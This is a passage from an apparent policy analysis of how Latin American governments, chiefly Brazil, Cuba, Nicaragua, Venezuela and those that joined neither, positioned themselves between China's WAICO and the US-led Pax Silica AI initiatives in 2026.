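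The government has also tried to attract private data centres from any country. In September 2025 it announced Redata, a regime that suspended federal taxes on equipment. In return, American and Chinese investors alike had to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest the equivalent of 2% of their equipment spending in research and development.

Brazil's AI bill is closer to European law than to US or Chinese policy. It would put heavier duties on systems that pose greater risks. According to the trade paper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), the Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in May 2026, along with a government bill to create a national system of AI regulation. A commentator in the paper warned that a law meant to give companies predictability could reduce it instead.

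In September 2025, a delegation from Brazil's free-market parliamentary group and representatives of three state governments spent four days meeting Silicon Valley companies to discuss AI and the bill, according to a foreign ministry cable (Itamaraty, 2026). The visit was not an official negotiation, but it shows that American companies still have willing listeners in Congress, which must also approve the WAICO agreement.

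Europe gives Brazil a third set of partners. In January 2026, Brazil and the EU recognized each other's data protection rules as comparable, which makes it easier to transfer personal data between the two. In June, they signed a digital partnership covering online platforms and public digital services, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU-Brazil partnership promises secure data transfers but raises key questions*. Europe cannot supply Brazil with the most advanced AI, but it has more experience regulating AI than the United States or China.

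### What scholars mean by hedging

Scholars developed the idea of hedging mainly to describe Southeast Asian countries caught between Washington and Beijing. Older theories gave a weaker state two main choices when a power threatened it. It could balance, by arming itself or finding allies, or bandwagon, by joining the stronger side. Evelyn Goh, writing about Southeast Asia in 2005, used "hedging" for the strategies of governments that could not settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality.

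Cheng-Chwee Kuik's definition of hedging is easier to test. A hedging state refuses to take sides, adopts measures that offset one another, and uses the mix to keep a fallback if relations with one power go wrong. The offsetting measures are essential because a country that accepts money from everyone is only diversifying unless it also protects itself against the risks of each partner.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper reserve the term "hedging" for countries that send ambiguous signals about their security interests, because nearly every country trades with both China and the United States. Brazil sends some ambiguous signals. It belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, but since 2019 it has also been a major non-NATO ally of the United States, a status that eases defence cooperation. WAICO has no military role, however, so Brazil's signature is only weak evidence of hedging under this definition.

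Cook, Bilhar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging Comes to Latin America*, cite all three approaches and apply the concept to Brazil. They compare governments from Lula to Bolsonaro and find that Brazil's hedging changed with the party in power, shifting against US supremacy in the region under left-wing governments and in favour of it under right-wing ones. They consider this unusual because scholars normally expect such swings in countries under heavier pressure from the great powers.

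This finding fits the events of 2026, but it risks making the concept of hedging too broad. If leaning toward Washington and leaning toward Beijing both count as hedging, almost any Brazilian policy could qualify. The term is useful only if some actions would show that a country is not hedging. For Brazil, these would include shutting out American suppliers at China's request, reserving minerals for Chinese buyers, or accepting rules that prevent cooperation with the United States.

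### Brazil's record against the definition

| Area | Hedging would mean | Alignment with China would mean | Brazil's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| International initiatives | Joining case by case | Joining China's and refusing America's as a rule | Signed WAICO; stayed out of the Belt and Road and Pax Silica |
| Private cloud and telecoms | Keeping suppliers from both powers | Restricting American suppliers | American companies lead in cloud; Huawei remains in mobile networks |
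| Computing for the state | Spreading new projects among suppliers | Favouring Chinese companies for new projects | Existing machines use American chips; major 2026 projects went to Huawei and iFlytek |
| Rare earths | Equal terms for investors | Preference for Chinese buyers | Open to any investor willing to refine in Brazil |
| AI rules | An independent law | Adopting Chinese rules or standards | A bill closer to the EU's, not yet law in May 2026 |
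| Disputes with Washington | Defending its position while keeping other ties | Using the dispute to cut ties | WTO case and visa refusals; American companies still operate freely |

The Belt and Road decision is the best evidence that Brazil can refuse China. In 2024 Amorim said Brazil would not join but would work with Chinese investors in other ways. He wanted closer relations without an accession contract and said "We are not entering into a treaty", according to The Kashmir Monitor's *Brazil joins India in rejecting China’s BRI*. Less than two years later Brazil signed a Chinese-sponsored treaty on AI. The government may see WAICO as less risky because it involves no loans or large construction projects and many other countries signed the same text.

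Brazil comes closest to aligning with China in computing for the state. One project with Huawei would be ordinary diversification in a market led by American companies, and it would give Brazil a fallback if Washington restricted chip exports. But Chinese suppliers would become a new dependence rather than a fallback if public research, government services and Portuguese-language models all came to rely on them. Brazil could reduce that risk by requiring software that also runs on other companies' chips and by keeping control of its data and models.

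### How writers read the signature

*Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026), an article in The Rio Times, calls the membership "a hedge in the US-China AI split". The term describes Brazil's wider policy better than the signing itself, because joining one power's organization protects a country only if it also keeps ties with the other. Brazil has no comparable new AI agreement with Washington, but it keeps its American cloud services and chips and its trade with the United States.

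The Rio Times' earlier article *Brazil Holds Back as Paraguay and Argentina Join Trump's Peace Council* describes the same habit in another context. According to the article, Paraguay and Argentina hoped that closeness to Washington would bring practical gains, while Brazil hoped that restraint would preserve its flexibility. Countries that join first may get better terms than those that wait. But Pax Silica had produced few practical gains by autumn, so Brazil had not yet lost much by staying out.

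Ettore Arpini, who founded the AI governance organization Plures, told Xinhua that Brazil could play a significant part in the geopolitics of AI by keeping links with both Chinese and Western initiatives. Belfer Center's country report on Brazil (2025) describes a long habit of keeping ties with different sides. In the late 2000s, Brazil helped to create BRICS, a South American union and a forum with India and South Africa, and it tried to negotiate a nuclear deal with Iran. Seen this way, joining WAICO is consistent with Brazil's preference for taking part wherever others are writing rules.

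Other Brazilian outlets described a clearer choice. Correio do Brasil's *Brasil rejeita ‘Pax Silica’, e integra governança global de IA* (2026) presents Brazil as having rejected the American project, and ISTOÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) calls WAICO a counterpoint to Pax Silica. Brazil did not sign the Declaration, but "rejected" is too strong, because a country can stay outside an initiative without having refused an invitation.

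A better argument for alignment is that nearly all the new AI commitments between Brazil and the two powers since May 2025 have been with China: the memorandum, the application centre, the iFlytek agreement, WAICO and the Huawei project. The American side of Brazil's hedge consists mostly of old commercial ties that companies built and the government inherited. Kazakhstan signed both the Pax Silica and WAICO texts, so a government that wanted formal ties with both sides could have them. By this measure, Lula has chosen China, even if Brazilian companies have not picked a side.

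This argument is persuasive about the current direction of Brazil's policy but less so about where it will lead. Brazil gave up no American supplier or buyer to make these agreements, and it kept offering rare earths to American investors after Washington imposed its first tariffs. It also had little to sign with the United States, because the May talks produced no minerals agreement and the tariff followed in July. Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza accept that Brazil is moving closer to China but deny that it is choosing China over the United States. They blame Washington for imposing tariffs and visa restrictions while Beijing offers markets and investment.

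US pressure explains Brazil's interest in Chinese AI better for the summer of 2026 than for the preceding year. It did not create that interest, which was already producing agreements in May 2025, but it did remove some of the reasons for caution. That may be why Lula felt able to announce a project with two blacklisted companies a few weeks before an election.

### What the October election means for WAICO

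The October 2026 presidential election directly affects ratification. Much of the work on the treaty is likely to fall to the next president, whose term begins on 5 January 2027, and the new Congress, which sits from 1 February. Lula, who sought another term, leads the government that signed the agreement. If he wins, he could present it to Congress as part of a policy of digital sovereignty, but he would still need votes from centrist and conservative legislators, many of whom want good relations with Washington.

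The leading opposition candidate, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, offered a closer relationship with the United States. Trump received him at the White House in May, and he met Secretary of State Marco Rubio separately. He discussed rare earths and tariffs and signalled more openness to American access to Brazil's critical minerals. His victory would make it more plausible that Brazil signs Pax Silica and less plausible that it ratifies WAICO.

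Electing Jair Bolsonaro's son would probably not end Brazil's cooperation with China. The elder Bolsonaro campaigned against China in 2018, but trade with China grew substantially during his presidency and he kept Brazil in BRICS. Farmers and mining companies that sell to China have influence with right-wing governments too. A right-wing president would be more likely to move Brazil closer to Washington than to stop balancing between the two powers, which is the pattern Cook and colleagues found in earlier changes of government.

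WAICO would be one of the easiest things for such a president to give up, because soy exports and mobile networks do not depend on it. Instead of withdrawing, he could avoid sending the agreement to Congress. Jair Bolsonaro did this with the Escazú Agreement, a regional treaty on environmental rights that Brazil signed in September 2018. Lula sent it to Congress in May 2023.

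## Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela: founding signatories under US sanctions or pressure

Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela had much less American technology to lose by signing the WAICO agreement than Brazil, which signed while its companies kept renting American computing power. Cuba signed during a US fuel blockade, two days after a nationwide blackout. Nicaragua signed with little publicity, and the best evidence that it did so is a commentary on the website of a pro-government radio station.

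Venezuela's signature is the hardest to explain, because US forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, six months earlier, and his former deputy was governing with Donald Trump's recognition.

### American chips and AI services

Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela could not easily buy advanced American chips, regardless of which agreements they signed. Under US export rules of October 2023, sellers need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to a country under a US arms embargo, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. All three countries were under such an embargo at the start of 2026. Washington imposed the most recent one, on Nicaragua, in March 2024, citing repression and security ties with Russia.

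Access to AI services is separate from access to chips, because customers can use a chatbot without importing any hardware. In 2025 OpenAI's list of supported countries included Nicaragua but left out Cuba and Venezuela. Anyone with a working computer can still download an open Chinese model, whether or not their country belongs to WAICO.

### Cuba: a minister under sanctions signs

Communications Minister Mayra Arevich Marín signed for Cuba. She said the step reaffirmed a commitment to inclusive AI governance that respects sovereignty, according to *Cuba Joins Global AI Cooperation Group Amid Severe Energy Crisis* (Richard Morales, 2026), an article on an exile news site hostile to the government. She also wanted to narrow the technology gap and promote open-source software.

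In a speech in Shanghai the next day, she listed public health, education, farming and disaster management as Cuba's priorities for AI. She warned that developing countries lack infrastructure and specialists and risk technological dependence, according to Prensa Latina's *Cuba defende na China uma governança multipolar e inclusiva da IA* (2026). Her warning also applies to dependence on China, since Huawei and other Chinese companies supplied much of the equipment in Cuba's telecoms network.

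The United States put Arevich on its sanctions list on 18 May (OFAC, *Cuba Designations and Designations Updates; Issuance of Russia-related General License*, 2026). She signed two months later, so the listing was not a punishment for joining WAICO. It was based on an executive order that Trump issued on 1 May, which lets Washington block foreigners who operate in Cuban energy, mining, finance or "any other sector of the Cuban economy", according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Imposing New Sanctions on Cuba* (2026).

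The order matters for AI because it reaches companies that sell no American products. Debevoise's *Trump Administration Significantly Expands Cuba Sanctions* (2026) explains that foreign banks that handle sanctioned Cuban business can lose their accounts with US banks. A Chinese company willing to sell servers to Cuba might still struggle to find a bank to take the payment or a ship to carry the equipment. Two large European shipping lines, Hapag-Lloyd and CMA CGM, suspended bookings to and from Cuba that month, The San Juan Daily Star reported.

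The older US embargo has long had exceptions, including for food. The United States sells Cuba several hundred million dollars' worth of goods in a typical year, much of it chicken, and buys almost nothing from the island. China is one of Cuba's main suppliers of manufactured goods.

### Talks with Washington and a failing grid

Cuba lost its main source of oil when the United States intervened in Venezuela on 3 January. An executive order of 29 January formalized a US oil blockade. The Rio Times' *Cuba Confirms Secret Talks with Washington and Releases 51 Prisoners* reports that on 13 March President Miguel Díaz-Canel admitted that no fuel ship had arrived for more than three months, and confirmed for the first time that his government was talking to Washington. Cuba released the 51 prisoners as a goodwill gesture, which the Vatican helped to arrange.

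The talks did not stop the sanctions. CBS News' *U.S. sanctions Cuban President Miguel Díaz-Canel in latest pressure on its leadership* (2026) reported that the United States sanctioned Díaz-Canel himself in early June. Washington sanctioned the state oil company about a week later. By July, Havana had little reason to think Washington would reward it for staying out of a Chinese AI organization.

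On the day Arevich signed, Cuba could generate 990 megawatts at peak, less than a third of demand, and had a shortfall of 2,240 megawatts, according to Richard Morales's figures. Power cuts in Havana exceeded 20 hours a day that month, and the year's fifth nationwide blackout came two days before the ceremony. One of the largest AI data centre sites now needs about as much electricity as the whole island was producing.

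Cuba therefore could not host large-scale computing, but cooperation could still help Cubans train in China, use Chinese servers remotely, or run small models on laptops and phones. Using remote servers requires a steady internet connection, which the blackouts also disrupt. Training is the easiest to deliver, but Cuba has lost more than a tenth of its population since 2020, mostly through emigration, and some of the newly trained specialists will probably leave too.

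Cuba has AI projects to build on. A national consortium formed in November 2025 has 22 founding members, including the University of Havana and the state telecoms company. Researchers have trained a language model, CecilIA, on Cuban data. In June 2026 the University of Pinar del Río signed an agreement with a Chinese technology company, but fuel shortages had forced universities to close temporarily that year, according to CiberCuba's *Agreement signed between the University of Pinar del Río* (2026).

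Several of Cuba's foreign partnerships are also older than WAICO. In April 2025, Cuba agreed with Russia to set up a joint AI laboratory. The University of Camagüey supports a joint research institute with China, described in Prensa Latina's *China and Cuba to do research in Artificial Intelligence together*. China's most useful contribution to Cuban computing may be the equipment for the solar parks that Cuba has been building since 2025, although without large batteries the parks cannot help meet peak demand in the evening.

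### Nicaragua: a signature with little publicity

China did not publish a full list of the founding signatories. Its foreign ministry and Xinhua named only a few, and the Russian agency Sputnik added Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Zol FM's *China impulsa la gobernanza global de la IA*. Casari (2026) writes in *IA*, a commentary published by La Nueva Radio YA in Managua, that 29 countries had joined, "entre ellos Nicaragua" ("among them Nicaragua").

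A count of the founders supports this. The Reuters report, as summarized by The Next Web, names six countries and adds ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, for a total of 28. Nicaragua would be the 29th. The name of the person who signed for Nicaragua is not public.

The government did not give a detailed reason either. Casari presents WAICO as a way to regulate AI through broad consultation and share its benefits, and insists that it will not become another forgotten UN body. This is close to Beijing's description, and Casari mentions no Nicaraguan need or project.

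### Nicaragua's return to Beijing

President Daniel Ortega's government broke with Taiwan and restored relations with China in December 2021. A free trade agreement between Nicaragua and China took effect on 1 January 2024. China provided credit for a gas storage site and a new international airport at Punta Huete, designed for up to 3.5 million passengers a year, according to Prensa Latina's *Nicaragua and China signed a credit agreement for two projects* (2023). Laureano Ortega Murillo manages the relationship with China. His parents are Ortega and Rosario Murillo, the president's wife and co-president.

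Nicaragua's trade agreement with China has done more for Chinese exporters than for Nicaraguan ones. China supplies a growing share of Nicaragua's imports but buys very little from it. The United States is still by far Nicaragua's largest customer, buying mainly clothing, gold, coffee and beef under a regional trade agreement that Washington has not cancelled. Nicaragua therefore has more trade to lose from a dispute with the United States than Cuba does. Washington has announced a tariff, due to begin in January 2027, on some Nicaraguan goods over labour and human rights abuses.

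Nicaragua's technology ties with China mostly concern telecoms and policing. In April 2025, Ortega received Huawei executives in Managua and said he was willing to expand cooperation with Chinese companies (Selser and Pelaez-Fernandez, 2025, *Nicaraguan President Ortega meets with Huawei executives*). In November 2026, Nahima Díaz, who heads the telecoms regulator, TELCOR, represented the government at China's World Internet summit (Jonathan Morales, 2026, *Avances tecnológicos y cooperación son destacados por Nicaragua en Cumbre Mundial*). The United States had sanctioned her in January 2022.

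On 4 December 2026 Nicaragua signed another Chinese-sponsored agreement, and this time it named the signer, Ambassador Ramiro Cruz. Nicaragua joined an international alliance against telecoms fraud and cybercrime promoted by China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, according to Jonathan Morales's *Nicaragua suscribe en China Convención Internacional contra el Fraude en Telecomunicaciones* (2026). The agreement's text is not public, and critics warn of risks to privacy, according to Prensa Libre's *Qué se sabe de la alianza cibernética* (2026).

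For Nicaraguans this alliance could matter more than WAICO. Fraud investigations depend on phone records, account details and location data, and a 2024 telecoms law already gave TELCOR broad powers to demand information from operators. Whether the alliance will lead to sharing such data with China depends on its unpublished text. Russia is also a partner in this field. It has trained Nicaraguan police for years, and in 2024 the United States sanctioned its training centre in Managua.

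### Who governed Venezuela when it signed

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. The Rio Times reported that Trump recognized her in March at the Shield of the Americas summit and called her "president-elect", although nobody had elected her. She was still president on 11 October, when she arrived in Rome for a UN food forum (González, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez*). Her government, not Maduro's, therefore signed the WAICO agreement in July.

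Washington's influence over that government came mainly through oil. Early in the year the United States took control of Venezuelan crude sales and the proceeds. Under US pressure, Rodríguez changed the law to open the industry to private investment. Trump's energy and interior secretaries visited to discuss raising output. American news outlets reported in January that the Trump administration had told her to cut economic ties with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

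Six months later her government signed a treaty in Shanghai alongside China, Russia and Cuba. Most Latin American governments stayed away, and hers might have been expected to do the same because it needed Washington's permission to spend its oil revenue.

### A founding member that said little

Venezuelan official media gave the signature little attention. Isabel Iturria, the vice president responsible for science and health, led the delegation to the Shanghai conference. Science Minister Yván Gil said the delegation gave the "newly founded" organization its firm backing, according to CiudadCCS's *Venezuela participa en Conferencia Mundial de IA en Shanghái* (2026). He did not say who had signed or mention that Venezuela had.

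State radio reported even less. *Venezuela participa en Conferencia Mundial de Inteligencia Artificial en Shanghái* (Padilla, 2026) describes Iturria's trip without mentioning WAICO. Another public station ran Xinhua's report of the ceremony without adding anything about Venezuela (Alfonzo, 2026, *Firman acuerdo de establecimiento de la Organización Mundial de Cooperación*). The report names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia.

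The silence might be deliberate, since a government in Rodríguez's position had good reason not to advertise a Chinese treaty, or it might be carelessness by newsrooms that reprint agency copy. Complete secrecy is unlikely, because Gil praised WAICO on a public channel.

### Why Caracas may have signed anyway

Rodríguez had courted Chinese AI companies as vice president. She toured the headquarters of iFlytek, the speech technology company that now works with Brazil's government, and said that only China could guarantee the Global South access to AI, according to Prensa Latina's *China and Venezuela strengthen artificial intelligence alliance*. Venezuela signed a memorandum with iFlytek in July 2025 (Fundación Andrés Bello, 2025).

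Venezuela's older ties to China are built into state systems. The Chinese company ZTE helped build the database behind the "fatherland card", an identity card that Maduro's government used to distribute food and benefits. Replacing such a system takes years under any president. China was also the main buyer of Venezuela's oil until January. Venezuela owes China at least $10 billion, and a gesture of goodwill in Shanghai would cost it less than a debt payment.

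The most likely explanation is that signing carried little risk. It created no duty to buy Chinese technology, and Washington's demands focused on oil, where Rodríguez was making concessions. In the week of the ceremony, her government was negotiating 30 oil and gas investment agreements. She may have judged, correctly so far, that the Trump administration would not jeopardize them over an organization that was not yet functioning.

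Venezuela does not appear to have changed its position since. It has not announced a withdrawal, but it had not ratified the agreement when China did in early November. Ratification will be a better test of its position than the signature was. The treaty would normally go to the National Assembly, which the ruling party controls and Rodríguez's brother Jorge leads, so a long delay would more likely reflect a government decision than opposition in parliament.

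### What WAICO offers, and the choice each country had

China's offer to developing countries is easy to accept because it asks for no minerals, factories or political reforms. At the Shanghai conference Xi promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training, seminars and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A government action plan issued the same day includes better access to computing power and support for open-source software, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

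But Xi made the offer to all of Latin America, not only to the four countries that had signed. Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela could probably have received training without joining, as they had before. Joining also gives them founder status and a seat in an organization whose members may write standards. Founder status matters more to governments that Washington excludes from other groups. Iran and Sudan, both under US sanctions, signed two weeks later, but so did Brunei and Togo, which are not under sanctions.

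Pax Silica was never open to Cuba, even though the island has large reserves of nickel and cobalt, which Pax Silica's members want and battery makers need. In May, Washington sanctioned Moa Nickel, a joint venture between a Cuban state company and the Canadian miner Sherritt that produces both metals, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Trump Administration Begins to Implement New Cuba Secondary Sanctions Regime* (2026). Sherritt then said it would leave. Unless Havana and Washington reach a much wider settlement, WAICO is the only one of the two groups open to Cuba.

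Nicaragua was in almost the same position. It has gold but no chip industry and no significant lithium or copper, and Washington treats its government as a security problem. It could have stayed out of both initiatives to protect its sales to the United States, but tariffs were already coming for other reasons, so Ortega and Murillo may have seen little to gain by doing so.

Venezuela had the most room to choose of the three. It has natural gas for power stations, bauxite for aluminium and a president whom Trump had recognized. But inviting Venezuela to join Pax Silica as a "trusted partner" would have been a large step for the United States only six months after US forces had seized the president's predecessor. Her practical alternative in July was to sign nothing and wait for a better US offer. She signed with China, but can still wait for that offer because neither text prevents a country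 from joining both.

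## Countries that signed neither, and the pressure to choose

As far as is publicly known, ten Latin American governments had joined neither initiative by late November 2026: Bolivia, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. One of them could be WAICO's 38th signatory, which joined between August and early November and whose identity is unconfirmed.

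Paraguay was also outside both until it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in October. Two months earlier, Reuters reported that US officials were drafting a letter telling partner governments that they could not belong to both initiatives. The US is not known to have sent it.

### Paraguay signs in October

Paraguay signed the Declaration on 23 October, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026). Foreign Minister Rubén Ramírez Lezcano signed at the State Department alongside Helberg. The lists that show Paraguay signing at the June summit were therefore wrong. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives 25 signatories in August, a total that must have included the EU if Paraguay became the 26th in October.

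President Santiago Peña said Paraguay wanted to produce technology as well as consume it, using its clean energy to attract investment and create jobs, according to La Nación's *Paraguay busca ganar protagonismo tecnológico tras su ingreso a Pax Silica* (2026). A less friendly headline in the daily ABC Color, *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (Riveros, 2026), described the signing as ceding energy and rare earths for AI data centres.

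Paraguay and the United States agreed to explore using Paraguay's minerals and hydropower for what the State Department called "super intelligence infrastructure in the Americas", according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). They announced no specific mine, data centre, company or sum of money. The declaration transfers nothing, so "ceding" is too strong a word for it.

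Hydropower is the stronger part of Paraguay's offer, since the country mines almost no metals. It shares two very large dams, Itaipú with Brazil and Yacyretá with Argentina, and has long sold those countries much of its half of the electricity. A data centre in Paraguay could use that power instead. But domestic demand is growing quickly, and the surplus may run out well before a data centre reaches the end of its life.

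For Paraguay, signing carried little diplomatic risk with Beijing. It is the only South American country that recognizes Taiwan, so it has no diplomatic relations with China to damage. Chinese goods make up about a third of its imports, but China buys almost nothing from it directly. The United States also buys little, because Paraguay sells mostly to Brazil and Argentina.

On the other side, Dominica is the only government in the wider region known to have joined WAICO since the founding ceremony.

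### The AI Opportunity Statement and a regional alternative

A government can sign the AI Opportunity Statement without joining Pax Silica. Bahrain did this in June, when its ambassador in Washington signed, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. In Latin America, only Argentina's and Chile's signatures are well documented. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama probably signed too, since they joined Pax Silica at the same summit. Paraguay may also have signed, which would explain why some lists of Pax Silica members included it four months before it joined.

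Some of the Statement's signatories outside Pax Silica could be Latin American, but none of the ten governments that joined neither initiative is a confirmed signatory. It is therefore unclear whether any of the ten would receive the draft US letter, which the State Department addressed to signatories.

The region also held its own AI meeting in the Dominican Republic on 25 and 26 June, the same days as the Pax Silica summit. Ministers and senior officials adopted a roadmap for AI governance and regulation in 2026–2027, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, supported the meeting. Delegates from more than 20 countries agreed to set up a group of specialists on AI and disinformation, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net.

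That is about twice as many countries from the region as had joined Pax Silica and WAICO combined. The Santo Domingo process can't supply chips or finance a data centre, so it doesn't replace either initiative. But a government that mainly wants help writing rules can take part without harming its relations with Washington or Beijing.

### Mexico, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay

None of these four governments appears to have publicly explained in detail why it stayed out. Their trade and recent dealings with the two powers suggest some possible reasons.

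**Mexico** has a large role in the AI supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn assembles AI servers near Guadalajara, and Mexico is one of the main suppliers of them to the United States. President Claudia Sheinbaum describes her policy toward Washington as cooperation without subordination. Mexico sends more than 80% of its exports to the United States and about 2% to China, though China supplies roughly a fifth of its imports. Joining WAICO would have risked antagonizing Washington before the review of the North American trade agreement, due on 1 July, and Mexico had already raised tariffs on many Chinese goods in January. Mexico nationalized its lithium in 2022, so sovereignty over minerals may be an obstacle to joining Pax Silica. It also had less need to sign the Declaration because it had reached a separate minerals agreement with Washington in February.

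**Colombia** was between governments during both ceremonies. Gustavo Petro, its first left-wing president, was due to hand over to a successor on 7 August. Petro had argued for wider relations beyond Washington and took Colombia into China's Belt and Road Initiative in May 2025. The United States revoked his visa that September and sanctioned him in October, so an invitation to become a "trusted partner" would have been awkward for both sides. But the United States buys about 30% of Colombia's exports and China about 5%, while each supplies around a quarter of its imports. That gave even Petro a reason not to risk another quarrel with Trump by joining WAICO. Colombia's new government can reconsider both texts.

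**Peru** was in a similar transition, with a presidential runoff on 7 June and an inauguration on 28 July. Its governments have generally welcomed investors from both powers, and it signed a minerals agreement with Washington in February. Peru is one of the world's largest copper producers and sells most of its copper to China. China buys more than a third of Peru's exports, about three times the US share, and supplies more of its imports than the US does. The Chinese shipping company COSCO controls the new port of Chancay, north of Lima, and Chinese state companies own Lima's electricity distributors. The Declaration's language on "undue access, influence, or control" would therefore be more uncomfortable for Peru than for most signatories. But Chile signed despite a similar dependence on Chinese copper buyers and Chinese owners in its electricity sector, so these ties did not rule out a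 signature. Peru may have avoided WAICO because it can already sell to China and borrow from Chinese banks without joining, and because it wants American investment in its mines.

**Uruguay** has the least to offer in minerals, but it has reliable renewable electricity, a large software industry for its size and a Google data centre. President Yamandú Orsi's government stresses multilateral cooperation and good relations with both the United States and China. Orsi took a large business delegation to Beijing in February 2026. China buys about a quarter of Uruguay's goods exports, mainly beef, soybeans and wood pulp, and supplies about a fifth of its imports. The US share of each is about a tenth, but Americans are the main clients of Uruguay's software companies. Publicly choosing a side could upset those clients or China. Uruguay did sign another AI agreement in 2025, the Council of Europe's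 treaty on AI, human rights and democracy.

### Close to Washington, but outside Pax Silica

The Shield of the Americas gives a rough measure of which governments are politically close to Washington. Leaders from twelve countries attended its launch in Doral, Florida, on 7 March 2026. José Antonio Kast was then Chile's president-elect, and Chile did not become a full member until September. The table compares attendance at the launch with participation in the two AI initiatives. It includes Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago, which were at Doral but are not usually considered part of Latin America.

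| | Joined Pax Silica | Joined WAICO | Known to have joined neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Shield launch | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | None | Bolivia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guyana, Honduras, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Not at the launch | None | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Colombia, Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay |

All six Latin American members of Pax Silica were at Doral, but so were six governments that have not signed the Declaration. Good relations with Trump were therefore not enough to get a government to sign.

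Ecuador is the most surprising absence. President Daniel Noboa is a close US ally, and his government reached a minerals agreement with Washington in February. Ecuador had also promised in 2025 not to discriminate against US companies, for example by taxing digital services. Guatemala, which was not at Doral, made the same promise, according to ITIF's *New US Trade Pacts Advance Open Digital Markets and Counter EU-Style Protectionism* (2025). Washington can evidently get commitments on technology policy from governments outside Pax Silica, and those commitments are more specific than anything in the Declaration.

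Ecuador's ties with China might make it cautious. The two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2024, and a Chinese company owns Mirador, Ecuador's largest copper mine. The comparison with Chile weakens this explanation, as it does for Peru.

Bolivia has some of the world's largest lithium resources but has barely begun to produce the metal. Rodrigo Paz, who became president in November 2025, inherited disputed lithium contracts that his predecessor had signed with Chinese and Russian companies. Until Bolivia resolves those disputes, it can't promise much lithium to anyone else.

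Honduras currently has little to contribute to an AI supply chain. The Dominican Republic hosted the regional AI summit on the same days as the Washington meeting, but the overlap is unlikely to have stopped its embassy from signing. The country is exploring for rare earths, so it may have more to offer later.

Some of these governments may not have received an invitation. Staying out doesn't necessarily exclude them from Pax Silica's projects. According to Bean, the second phase of PaxPass, the cargo scheme planned for Panama, covers several Latin American economies and non-members elsewhere, such as Indonesia. If non-members can use the scheme, they have less reason to sign.

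### The draft letter

On 14 August, Reuters revealed a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The letter calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" that a country cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and asks governments to "choose deliberately". Countries that also signed up for China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition.

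The text doesn't mention China, but an unnamed US official left no doubt that China was the target, telling Reuters that officials had drafted it to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

The threat affects the recipients differently. About ten had signed only the Statement, so they had no Pax Silica membership to lose. For them, the letter would amount to a warning that joining WAICO could keep them out of Pax Silica later. The five Latin American members of Pax Silica at the time had not joined WAICO, so they could comply by doing nothing. Brazil is not known to have signed the Statement and would probably not receive the letter.

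A government that wanted to stay in both initiatives could argue that WAICO's expectations do not conflict with those of Pax Silica, and point to Chinese state television's assurance that joining does not affect cooperation with third parties. The Declaration also has no procedure for removing a member. But Washington runs the summits and decides which projects to support, so it could still exclude a country in practice.

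The draft was much stricter than Helberg's earlier public position. In January he said he was not interested in a "purity test", because anyone who applied one would "quickly run out of friends" (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). WAICO had no signed agreement or members at the time. Kazakhstan's decision to join both initiatives seems to have made this general tolerance of ties with China a practical problem.

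It is unclear whether the draft reflected settled policy. It was undated, and Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they might change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". On 5 September, Wong and colleagues still treated the draft as a letter Washington might never send, and no one has publicly confirmed since then that it was sent.

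The leaked letter may have discouraged governments from joining WAICO even though it was not sent. Eight countries joined in the last two days of July, but only one more had joined by 9 November. However, the governments keenest to join may already have done so by the end of July. Pax Silica also grew slowly, gaining only one known signatory, Paraguay, between August and late October.

### How Latin America and China responded

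Latin American governments do not appear to have responded publicly to the leaked draft. The five that belonged to Pax Silica had no dual membership to defend, and the others had little reason to comment on a letter they might never receive. Newspapers did cover the subject. In Panama, *Pax Silica vs WAICO* (de La Espriella, 2026) called the rivalry a cold war over AI. Paraguay signed in October, so the reported ultimatum did not deter every new member, but Paraguay had an easy choice because it recognizes Taiwan.

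The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that China criticized the American approach, saying making countries choose would hinder global progress and serve nobody's interests. The summary does not identify who said this, so it is weak evidence of an official reply.

Chinese state media answered at greater length by quoting experts. In the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market. Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, warned that dividing the industry would raise supply-chain costs. He also argued that AI developers need industries to use their products, so China's large manufacturing sector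 is important to American companies too.

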